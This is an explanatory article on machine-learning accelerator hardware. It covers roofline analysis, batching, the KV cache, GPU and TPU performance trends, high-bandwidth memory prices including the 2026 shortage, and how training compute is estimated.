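# Hardware trends in machine learning and their effect on model design and size

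## How accelerators run neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions or trillions of parameters. Nearly all of these models run on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and NVIDIA dominates the GPU market. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

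Accelerators perform some kinds of calculation far faster than others, and their speed, memory and price improve at different rates. These differences help determine which architectures, meaning ways of arranging a network's layers and operations, are practical, and whether hardware trends favour large models or small ones. Both depend largely on whether a chip spends its time on arithmetic or on waiting for data.

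### What a network computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. The main step in a layer is multiplying the vector by a matrix of parameters. Each number in the result is a sum of all the input numbers, each weighted by one parameter, which is why parameters are also called weights. The layer then applies a simple function to the results, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes them on. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications", which is a fair approximation for counting arithmetic operations.

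Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOP per token. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore performs about 26 billion FLOP per token.

Training takes more computation than inference, the use of the finished model. During training, the model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made it smaller. Finding those directions takes two more matrix multiplications for each original one, to trace the error back to the layer's inputs and to its parameters. Training therefore needs about 6N FLOP per token. Inference leaves the parameters fixed and needs only 2N FLOP per token.

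In both cases the chip processes many tokens together, as a batch. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which described Google's first TPU, explains that fetching the weights takes a lot of time and energy, and that batching lets many examples share each fetch. With a batch of B tokens, the vector becomes a matrix with B rows, and the layer multiplies one matrix by another.

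### CPUs, GPUs and TPUs

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) can run any program. For each calculation, it loads values from memory, computes the result, and stores it. Much of its circuitry controls which operation runs next. Matrix multiplication makes little use of that flexibility because it repeats one multiplication and one addition an enormous number of times, in an order known in advance.

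GPUs, which began as chips for drawing images, exploit the repetition by running thousands of small arithmetic units in parallel. The H100, a data-centre GPU, has 16,896 such units for 32-bit numbers, in 132 groups called streaming multiprocessors (NVIDIA, 2022). It also has 528 tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices directly. NVIDIA introduced tensor cores in 2017. The first ones multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In NVIDIA's launch figures, the H100's tensor cores reach 1,000 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, and its ordinary cores reach 120 trillion. A network whose main operations do not take the form of matrix multiplication therefore cannot use almost nine-tenths of the chip's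 peak 16-bit speed.

The TPU takes the specialisation further. Its matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add circuits with wires between neighbours. The chip first loads a block of weights into the grid, one weight per circuit. Input numbers then flow in from the side. Each circuit multiplies the input by its weight, adds the partial sum from the neighbour above, and sends the new sum down. Finished sums come out at the bottom. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* points out that the grid needs no memory access during the multiplication, whereas a GPU's arithmetic units read their inputs from registers or shared memory and write the results back for every calculation. Avoiding these memory accesses saves energy as well as time, because reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than arithmetic does. In the first TPU, the grid measured 256 by 256, and control circuitry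 took up only 2% of the chip.

The grid has a fixed shape, though, so a matrix smaller than the grid leaves part of it idle. Most TPUs have used 128 by 128 grids. The sixth-generation TPU uses a 256 by 256 grid, so a layer's dimensions have to be twice as large to fill it, according to *How to Think About TPUs* in How To Scale Your Model.

All of these circuits need data, but fast memory is scarce. Each of the H100's multiprocessors has 256 kilobytes (KB) of fast memory, about 34 megabytes (MB) across the chip, and they share another 50 MB. All other data on the GPU is stored in 80 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed next to the processor. NVIDIA gives the HBM's bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between it and the chip, as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Data from other GPUs arrives over NVIDIA's NVLink connections at up to 0.45 trillion bytes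 per second, and data from the host computer at 0.064 trillion.

On TPUs, on-chip memory feeds the matrix unit about 22 times as fast as HBM does, but only small models fit in it. Google's TPU 8t, a 2026 training chip, has 128 MB of on-chip memory and 216 GB of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. A model with 13 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 26 GB, so its weights must be stored in HBM and moved to the arithmetic units for each new batch.

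### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

An operation on an accelerator requires both arithmetic and data transfer. The arithmetic takes the number of FLOP divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s, and the transfer takes the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. A chip can usually fetch the next block of data while it works on the current one, so the operation takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. An operation is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if the transfer does. In a memory-bound operation, some of the arithmetic units sit idle.

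Which case applies depends on the operation's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved from memory. The roofline model puts this in one formula:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, the formula is a line that slopes upward and then becomes flat, which is why it is called the roofline model. The line flattens at an intensity equal to the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. Faster arithmetic units increase speed only above that intensity, and faster memory only below it.

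Take a weight matrix with D rows and F columns, stored at one byte per parameter, and a batch of B tokens. The multiplication performs 2BDF FLOP. The chip reads DF bytes of weights and BD bytes of inputs, and writes BF bytes of outputs:

arithmetic intensity = 2BDF / (DF + BD + BF)

If B is much smaller than D and F, the weights account for most of the traffic and the expression simplifies to about 2B FLOP per byte, regardless of the size of the matrix.

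NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 list 3,958 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, but according to a footnote on its datasheet, speeds are half as high without sparsity, a feature that skips zeros in matrices with a particular pattern. The speed for ordinary matrices is therefore about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the memory bandwidth of 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second gives about 600 FLOP per byte. Setting 2B equal to 600 gives a batch of about 300 tokens.

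For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, about 67 million parameters, the times work out as follows, ignoring the traffic in inputs and outputs:

| Tokens in the batch | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 microseconds | 0.07 microseconds | 0.3% |
| 30 | 20 microseconds | 2 microseconds | 10% |
| 300 | 20 microseconds | 20 microseconds | about 100% |
| 3,000 | 20 microseconds | 200 microseconds | about 100% |

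When a batch has fewer than 300 tokens, adding another takes almost no extra time, because the chip has to read the weights anyway. Above 300, the time grows in proportion to the batch size.

The threshold barely changes with the number format if the weights and the arithmetic use the same one. With 16-bit numbers, each weight takes two bytes, which halves the intensity, but the H100's peak speed halves too. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a threshold of 298 tokens for the H100 at 16 bits and 240 for a TPU v5e. Storing weights in 8 bits while calculating in 16 cuts the TPU's threshold to 120, because there is less data to transfer for the same amount of arithmetic. Newer chips can have a higher threshold. NVIDIA's 2026 figures for a site with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs imply about 875 FLOP per byte at 8 bits, or a batch of nearly 440 tokens.

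Narrow matrices need bigger batches because inputs and outputs make up more of their memory traffic. With all three terms in the formula, an 8,192-wide matrix reaches the H100's peak at a batch of about 320 tokens, while a 1,024-wide one needs around 700. In practice, H100s usually reach 80 to 85% of their peak, and TPUs closer to 95%.

Jouppi and colleagues' measurements of six networks can be used to check how well this crude model predicts real speeds. The networks represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres at the time. The first TPU had a peak of 92 trillion operations per second but a memory bandwidth of only 34 billion bytes per second, so the corner of its roofline was very far to the right. The ceilings below come from applying the formula to those figures. The second column counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation, as the paper does.

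| Network | Operations per byte of weights | Roofline ceiling (trillion/s) | Measured (trillion/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) are plain stacks of weight matrices, and the LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) process a sequence step by step. Both were limited by memory bandwidth and used a small fraction of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The CNNs (convolutional neural networks) apply the same few weights at every position in an image, so they perform far more arithmetic per byte read from memory. Four of the six networks came within about 15% of their performance ceilings.

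The roofline is an upper limit, and a network whose shape fits the chip badly can fall far short of it. Poor fit explains much of both misses. LSTM1 used 600-by-600 matrices, which need nine blocks of 256 by 256 and fill only 61% of them. Some of CNN1's layers were too shallow to fill the grid, so about half of the circuits held no useful weights even when the grid was running. CNN1 also had four layers with little reuse of weights, and the chip spent about 35% of its cycles waiting for weights to load.

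Reusing data raises a network's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved. Multiplying two large matrices is one of the few common operations in which arithmetic grows faster than data. Doubling the side of square matrices requires eight times the FLOP but only four times the bytes. A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pairwise and adds up the results, performs half a FLOP per byte at 16 bits, regardless of the lists' length. A hypothetical network that used a different weight matrix for every input would stay at about 2 FLOP per byte with 8-bit weights, so increasing the batch size would never make it compute-bound.

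The same reasoning applies to the links between chips. Suppose two TPUs share a matrix multiplication by splitting the dimension D between them, so each produces partial sums that the other needs. The arithmetic grows with D, but the amount of data exchanged does not. In the textbook's example, with a link of 45 billion bytes per second, the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if D exceeds about 8,800. A larger batch would not change this threshold, because it increases the arithmetic and the exchange in the same proportion, so the model itself has to be wide enough to meet it.

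### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which combine weight matrices with attention, an operation that lets each token use information from earlier tokens. The model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more the corresponding value contributes to the result. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid processing the entire text again for every new token.

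Running a transformer splits into two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once and fills the cache. A prompt of 1,000 tokens acts as a batch of 1,000, well past the H100's threshold, so prefill is usually compute-bound. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens prefill to training, which also pushes large batches through the same weights. In decode, the model produces its output one token at a time, and each step depends on the token before it. A single user's request is therefore a batch of one, and according to the table above, the weight multiplications run at 0.3% of the H100's peak speed. The two stages differ so much that operators often run them on separate servers.

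Batching many users' requests makes decode more efficient because the accelerator reads the weights once for all of them. The economics of large services depend partly on this. But reaching the threshold means generating 300 people's answers at once on one copy of the model. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* describes even the TPU v5e's threshold of 240 as difficult to reach outside bulk jobs, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

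In a standard transformer, attention during decode is memory-bound at any batch size. Requests share the weights, but each has its own cache of keys and values. The chip reads every cached number, typically two bytes, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity stays at about 1 FLOP per byte as the batch grows. In prefill, all the tokens of the prompt use the same keys and values, so the intensity rises to about half the number of tokens.

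The caches are also large. A layer has several attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run in parallel, and each stores its own keys and values:

cache size = 2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × heads × layers × tokens

A transformer generating text keeps a cache of keys and values for the tokens it has processed. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, has 40 layers of 40 heads, and for every token each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the cache for one text of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB, and the caches for four such texts take more memory than the model's 26 GB of parameters. Later Llama models shrank the cache by letting several heads share keys and values.

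For small batches, the shortest possible time for a decode step is simply the time it takes to read everything once:

step time = (batch size × cache size + parameter size) / memory bandwidth

The textbook gives the example of a 30-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, running on 16 TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context and a 0.8 GB cache per request. With four requests, a step, which generates one token per request, takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent reading weights. With 256 requests, the weight multiplications become compute-bound and a step takes about 21 milliseconds, with 5 spent on that arithmetic and 16 on reading caches. Total output rises from about 1,600 tokens per second to about 12,000, but each user waits about eight times as long for the next token.

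## How fast arithmetic, memory and prices have changed

Between 2007 and 2025, the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 17 months, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. Later chips have therefore tended to need more FLOP per byte to reach their peak speed, which in practice means bigger batches or wider models. Prices also rose, but much more slowly than speed, so a dollar bought more arithmetic over time.

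Del Sozzo and colleagues measured these rates from the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. They fitted an exponential curve to each specification, once using all the GPUs and once using only the fastest GPU of each year.

| Specification | All GPUs: growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Fastest GPUs: growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 | 69% | 1.32 |
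| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 | 58% | 1.5 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 | 30% | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 30% | 2.68 |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 | 23% | 3.39 |
| Power | 5% | 15 | 9% | 8.45 |

The fastest GPUs improved more quickly than the whole range of GPUs on every technical measure, but their price and power consumption also grew more quickly. The Tesla C870 of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, and the Blackwell Ultra B300 of 2025 is rated at 1,100. Per dollar, the fastest GPUs improved slightly more slowly than the whole range.

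By contrast, the 64-bit speed of the fastest GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but neural networks do not. Tensor cores and 64-bit circuits share the limited space on the chip, and NVIDIA has given more of it to tensor cores.

All the speeds are theoretical peaks from NVIDIA's documents and assume a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly. The price figures are less reliable. NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its top chips because large customers negotiate their own, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their price analysis.

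### Computing speed per dollar

For all the GPUs with known prices, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, which means it doubled about every two years. That calculation gives a GPU that few people bought as much weight as a best-seller. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a series that weights each chip by its sales:

speed per dollar in a quarter = total speed of the chips sold / total amount spent on them

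Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that doubles its operations per second by halving the width of its numbers is no faster. The series covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese makers. Spending is in constant 2025 dollars.

From early 2023 to the end of 2025, speed per dollar grew at a fitted rate of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% for the annual rate. Without the adjustment for inflation, the rate is 45%. But an exponential curve fits these three years badly, because speed per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. The first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40% a year.

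The reason for the jump is that buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Until mid-2024 most of the money went on the H100 and its close relative the H200, and Epoch's estimate of the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, took 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. These are the figures for the last quarter of 2025:

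| Chip | Speed per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| NVIDIA GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | 26% |
| NVIDIA GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 15% |

The series contains only one change of generation, which is not enough to establish a steady rate. The interval of 36% to 66% reflects the scatter of 12 quarterly figures around a curve, so it is of little use for predicting the size or timing of the next jump.

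The Amazon and Google chips score highly in large part because of how Epoch counts prices. For NVIDIA's chips, Epoch uses what customers paid, including NVIDIA's large profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips for their own data centres, so Epoch uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably pay more. This difference greatly affects comparisons between a TPU and a GPU, but it affects the overall trend much less because NVIDIA received most of the money.

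Number formats also affect the result, even though the measure adjusts for their width. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, NVIDIA's 2016 chip, for 5.5 times the price, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. But in 16-bit arithmetic, Epoch's table of chip speeds lists 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Blackwell Ultra and 2.1 × 10^13 for the P100, a ratio of about 120. The rest of the 200 seems to come from Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit mode, which is about three times as fast as its 8-bit mode, whereas halving the width usually only doubles the speed. For 16-bit work, the gain in cost-effectiveness is closer to 22-fold.

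### Why published growth rates differ

Epoch AI estimates that raw 16-bit speed has grown by 36% a year, far below the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. One cause is that Epoch AI's hardware database covers more than 180 accelerators from many makers, including some that few people use. The other is that Epoch AI tracks ordinary cores and tensor cores as separate series, so neither growth rate includes the jump from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever is faster in each GPU, reasoning that the two kinds of circuit share the same chip area, so their trend includes the jump.

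The combined series seems better for describing the past, since people who trained neural networks switched to tensor cores and got the extra speed. It is a riskier basis for a forecast, because the gain from introducing tensor cores can happen only once.

The choice of start year has a similar effect. In Epoch's table, 16-bit performance rises from 2.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the P100 of April 2016, which had no tensor cores, to 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the Blackwell B200 of March 2024, a doubling every 1.2 years. If the series starts with the V100 of June 2017, the first GPU with tensor cores, the doubling time is 1.6 years.

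Older studies mostly measured 32-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) examined 47 accelerators and found that this speed doubled every 2.3 years. On average, the same chips ran about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, and the H100 ran about 15 times as fast, so a 32-bit series leaves out much of the gain in speed after 2016. The study also found that memory size and bandwidth doubled about every four years. Its data ended before Blackwell raised the bandwidth of NVIDIA's best GPU from 3.35 to 8 trillion bytes per second.

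Epoch AI's first study of GPU prices covered 470 models, most of them ordinary graphics cards, and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning, and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch was cautious about the faster rate for the machine learning GPUs because AI laboratories may have moved from mid-range GPUs to better ones over the period. Earlier estimates by other researchers ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and some were based on very small samples.

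| Estimate | Chips | What it counts | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | | | |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, with tensor cores | 1.43 |
| Epoch AI | Accelerators from many makers | 16-bit, tensor cores separate | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 32-bit, tensor cores separate | 2.3 |
| **Speed per dollar** | | | |
| Epoch AI | 24 accelerators sold in 2023–2025, weighted by sales | Any format, adjusted for width | 1.7 |
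| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs with known prices | 16-bit, with tensor cores | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.46 |

The estimates for speed per dollar range from 1.7 to 2.5 years, which is narrower than the range for speed. They cover different periods and kinds of chip, so part of that agreement may be luck.

### Huang's law and the sources of the gains

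NVIDIA's own accounts give much faster rates. The trend is called Huang's law, after NVIDIA founder Jensen Huang. An early version had GPUs improving 25-fold every five years. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes a 1,000-fold gain in the inference speed of a single GPU over a decade, and credits IEEE Spectrum with the name. By 2024 Huang was presenting a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, a doubling every 0.8 years.

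That last figure compares unlike quantities, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out. The P100 performs 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while the B200's 20,000 trillion is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. On 16-bit numbers without sparsity, the B200 reaches about 2,200 trillion, or about 115 times the P100's speed. The remaining factor of nine comes from using 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Some models can use both, but a developer who needs 16-bit numbers doesn't benefit from either.

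The sources of the gains matter for the future because some are close to running out. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gave a breakdown for inference on the company's GPUs between 2012 and 2024 in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024).

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Narrower number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Specialised instructions, including tensor cores | 12.5 |
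| Manufacturing process, from 28 nanometres to 4 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| Chip area | 2 |
| All together | about 5,000 |

Narrower number formats contributed the most to the increase in arithmetic speed. Smaller transistors, the traditional source of progress in computing, account for a factor of only three. Narrowing a number shrinks the multiplier it needs by an even larger factor, so cutting the width to an eighth made arithmetic more than eight times faster.

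Specialised instructions help because a chip uses energy on every instruction before it does any arithmetic. In Dally's figures, which are for an older manufacturing process, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. One tensor-core instruction performs a block of a matrix multiplication and uses 110 picojoules on arithmetic, so the overhead is roughly a quarter of the arithmetic energy.

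The breakdown does not list power separately, but Dally reports that speed improved 5,000-fold while energy efficiency improved 1,250-fold, so the 2024 chip uses about four times as much power as the 2012 one.

The factors are rounded, and they come from a company with an interest in showing that its designs matter more than its suppliers' factories. They also overlap, because denser transistors made room for the tensor cores. Still, the specifications of the latest chips fit the general picture. Dally's slides from a year earlier, Hot Chips' *NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), end with the H100 and a gain of 1,000. Between the two talks, the factor for number formats rose from 16 to 32, the factor for the manufacturing process rose from 2.5 to 3, and chip area appeared as a new factor of 2. The B200 consists of two dies, each as large as current equipment can make. At 16 bits, each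 die performs about 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s, only about 11% more than an H100, so nearly all of the B200's advantage in 16-bit arithmetic comes from having twice as much silicon.

Adding silicon costs money, so it raises a chip's speed faster than its speed per dollar. Number formats are also close to a limit, because designers can halve the width only twice more to go from four bits to one. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that widths will keep falling. Huang's law is therefore a poor guide to the next decade, even if NVIDIA's 1,000-fold figure is arithmetically correct.

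### The gap between arithmetic and memory

Computer architects call the slower growth of memory the memory wall. Its size follows from the doubling times. At 1.43 years per doubling, 16-bit speed doubles 0.70 times a year. At about 3.35 years, roughly the figure for both memory size and bandwidth, memory doubles 0.30 times a year. The difference is the growth of the ratio between them:

1/1.43 − 1/3.35 ≈ 0.40 doublings per year, or one every 2.5 years

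Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted the ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth directly and found that it grew 32.5% a year, which gives the same doubling time.

The ratio of a GPU's peak 16-bit arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth, which marks the corner of the roofline, rose from about 29 operations per byte for the P100 of 2016 to about 300 for the H100 of 2022. At 16 bits, this ratio is also roughly the batch size needed to reach peak speed.

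The ratio has grown in steps, though, which an 18-year trend line hides. It rose tenfold, mostly because of tensor cores, and then paused. The B200 has more than twice the H100's 16-bit speed, but its bandwidth rose by slightly more, so it needs a batch of about 275. The ratio appears to be rising again with the Rubin generation, to nearly one and a half times the H100's at 8 bits.

Ma and Patterson illustrate the memory wall with NVIDIA's GPUs, whose speed at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The ratio of speed to bandwidth therefore doubled only about every 4.5 years. It grew faster for neural networks, which use narrower number formats. Extending the 64-bit comparison past 2022 would be misleading, because NVIDIA has been removing 64-bit circuits.

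Bandwidth grows slowly partly because of how HBM works. A stack of memory dies exchanges data with the processor through a fixed number of pins, and its bandwidth is the number of pins multiplied by the speed of each. Ma and Patterson list the maximum for each generation:

| Generation | Year | Speed per pin (billion bits/s) | Pins | Bandwidth per stack (billion bytes/s) | Maximum capacity (gibibytes) |
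|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1.0 | 1,024 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 2.4 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 3.6 | 1,024 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 6.4 | 1,024 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 9.8 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 64 |

Bandwidth per HBM stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, doubling every 3.25 years. HBM4 has more bandwidth than HBM3E only because it has twice as many pins, each of which is slower. Chip makers have also put more stacks on each GPU, from four on the V100 to eight on Blackwell. But the connections to memory run along the processor's edges, so doubling the area of a square die doubles the room for arithmetic but adds only about 40% more room for those connections.

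The same limits apply to NVIDIA's competitors, because they also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AMD's best GPU of 2025, the MI355X, is slightly faster than NVIDIA's B300 at 16-bit arithmetic and has 288 GB of HBM, compared with the B300's 270 GB.

The gap between arithmetic and memory is even wider per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that memory size per dollar of GPU grew by 9% a year and bandwidth per dollar by 8%, without adjusting for inflation. At the estimated rates, the amount of 16-bit arithmetic a dollar buys doubles in two years, while the amount of bandwidth takes nine. Training and prefill, which are usually compute-bound, have therefore gained far more from better chips than small-batch decode has. Narrower formats help decode too, because the chip has fewer bytes to read.

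The speeds of links between chips have also grown unevenly. Epoch AI found that PCI Express, the standard connection between a computer and its accelerators, went from 32 billion bytes per second in 2011 to 128 billion in 2023, doubling every six years. NVIDIA's NVLink reached 900 billion bytes per second on the H100, counting both directions, so fast communication is available mainly between chips on the same maker's private network.

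### Memory prices and the shortage of 2026

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and DRAM is improving more slowly than it used to. According to Ma and Patterson, the capacity of a DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten. HBM makers have compensated by stacking up to 16 dies instead of the original four, but tall stacks are harder to manufacture and package.

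High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became more expensive per gigabyte while ordinary memory became cheaper. Ma and Patterson calculate that the price of HBM rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Their source is a 2024 report by Citi Research, so the later figures were presumably forecasts. The price per gigabyte of DDR4, a common kind of DRAM, fell 46% from 2022 to 2025.

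Ordinary memory also became far more expensive in 2026. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that buyers on contract paid $48 for 16 gigabits of DDR5 in September 2026, up from $8.70 eleven months earlier. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) reports the fourth quarterly increase in a row by Samsung, one of the three main suppliers.

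HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factory capacity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved production towards HBM for AI chips, which left less ordinary DRAM for phones, PCs and servers. Memory makers renegotiate ordinary DRAM prices every quarter but usually fix HBM prices for a year, so HBM prices lagged and ordinary DRAM became more profitable. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) describes Korean reports that, by June, SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of production lines to HBM4 and shifting capacity back to ordinary DRAM.

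HBM prices now look set to catch up. In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who thought prices could more than double. In September, the market research firm TrendForce forecast a 121% rise in the average price for 2027 (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점* (권, 2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost $4 to $5 per gigabit in 2027, about twice its 2026 price. These forecasts are firmer than most because Samsung and SK Hynix have already agreed their 2027 HBM prices with their main customers.

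At $4 to $5 per gigabit, the memory in a GPU with 288 GB of HBM4 would cost about $9,000 to $11,500, roughly $5,000 more than at the 2026 price. By comparison, an entire H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. Epoch's series on speed per dollar ends in 2025, before nearly all of these price increases, so its growth rate of 49% a year may be too high for later years.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary widely. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory maker, does not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Both companies sell memory and benefit when customers expect scarcity. Bernstein expects ordinary DRAM prices to peak within 12 months and fall gradually from 2028. New factories should reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and the Harvard professor Willy Shih told Fortune that memory booms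 have always ended when such capacity arrived. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) raises the possibility that a glut will follow. Ma and Patterson expect the earlier pattern to return in the long run, with HBM becoming more expensive and ordinary DRAM cheaper.

The shortage may temporarily reverse the growth of memory per chip, one of the steadier trends in accelerators. 박 reported that designers of GPUs and custom AI chips are considering memory stacks of 8 dies instead of 12. The smaller stacks cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte, because each stack needs a base die regardless of height. But each GPU would use less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for more GPUs.

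## Forecasting the total compute available

The size of the network a developer can train depends on the speed and price of chips, on how many the developer can buy, power and connect, and on how long they run. People have been forecasting the total compute available since at least 2018, with mixed success.

### The training compute identity

Forecasts of training compute start from an identity:

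training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, and three months is about 7.9 million seconds. If 100,000 H100s reach 40% of their peak for that long, the total is

100,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is slightly more than the largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 (2025), which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

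Utilisation, the share of peak performance that chips achieve, is hard to know from outside. A single H100 multiplying large matrices can exceed 80% of its peak, but chips in a training run also wait for memory and for each other. In the 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin puts utilisation at 30 to 75%.

Someone who knows the network's design can instead count its operations, which come to about 6N FLOP per training token for a language model with N parameters. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* used both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet was trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, which gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 33%. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and estimates for the newest models are probably less accurate,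 because companies now rarely publish the number of parameters or chips.

### How fast compute is growing

Because the identity is a product, the growth rates of its factors multiply. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the leading models since 2018. Chip speed grew 41% a year, the number of chips 69%, and the length of training 53%. Together these give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth in training compute, because data on some factors are missing for some models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch had estimates for only 22 models.

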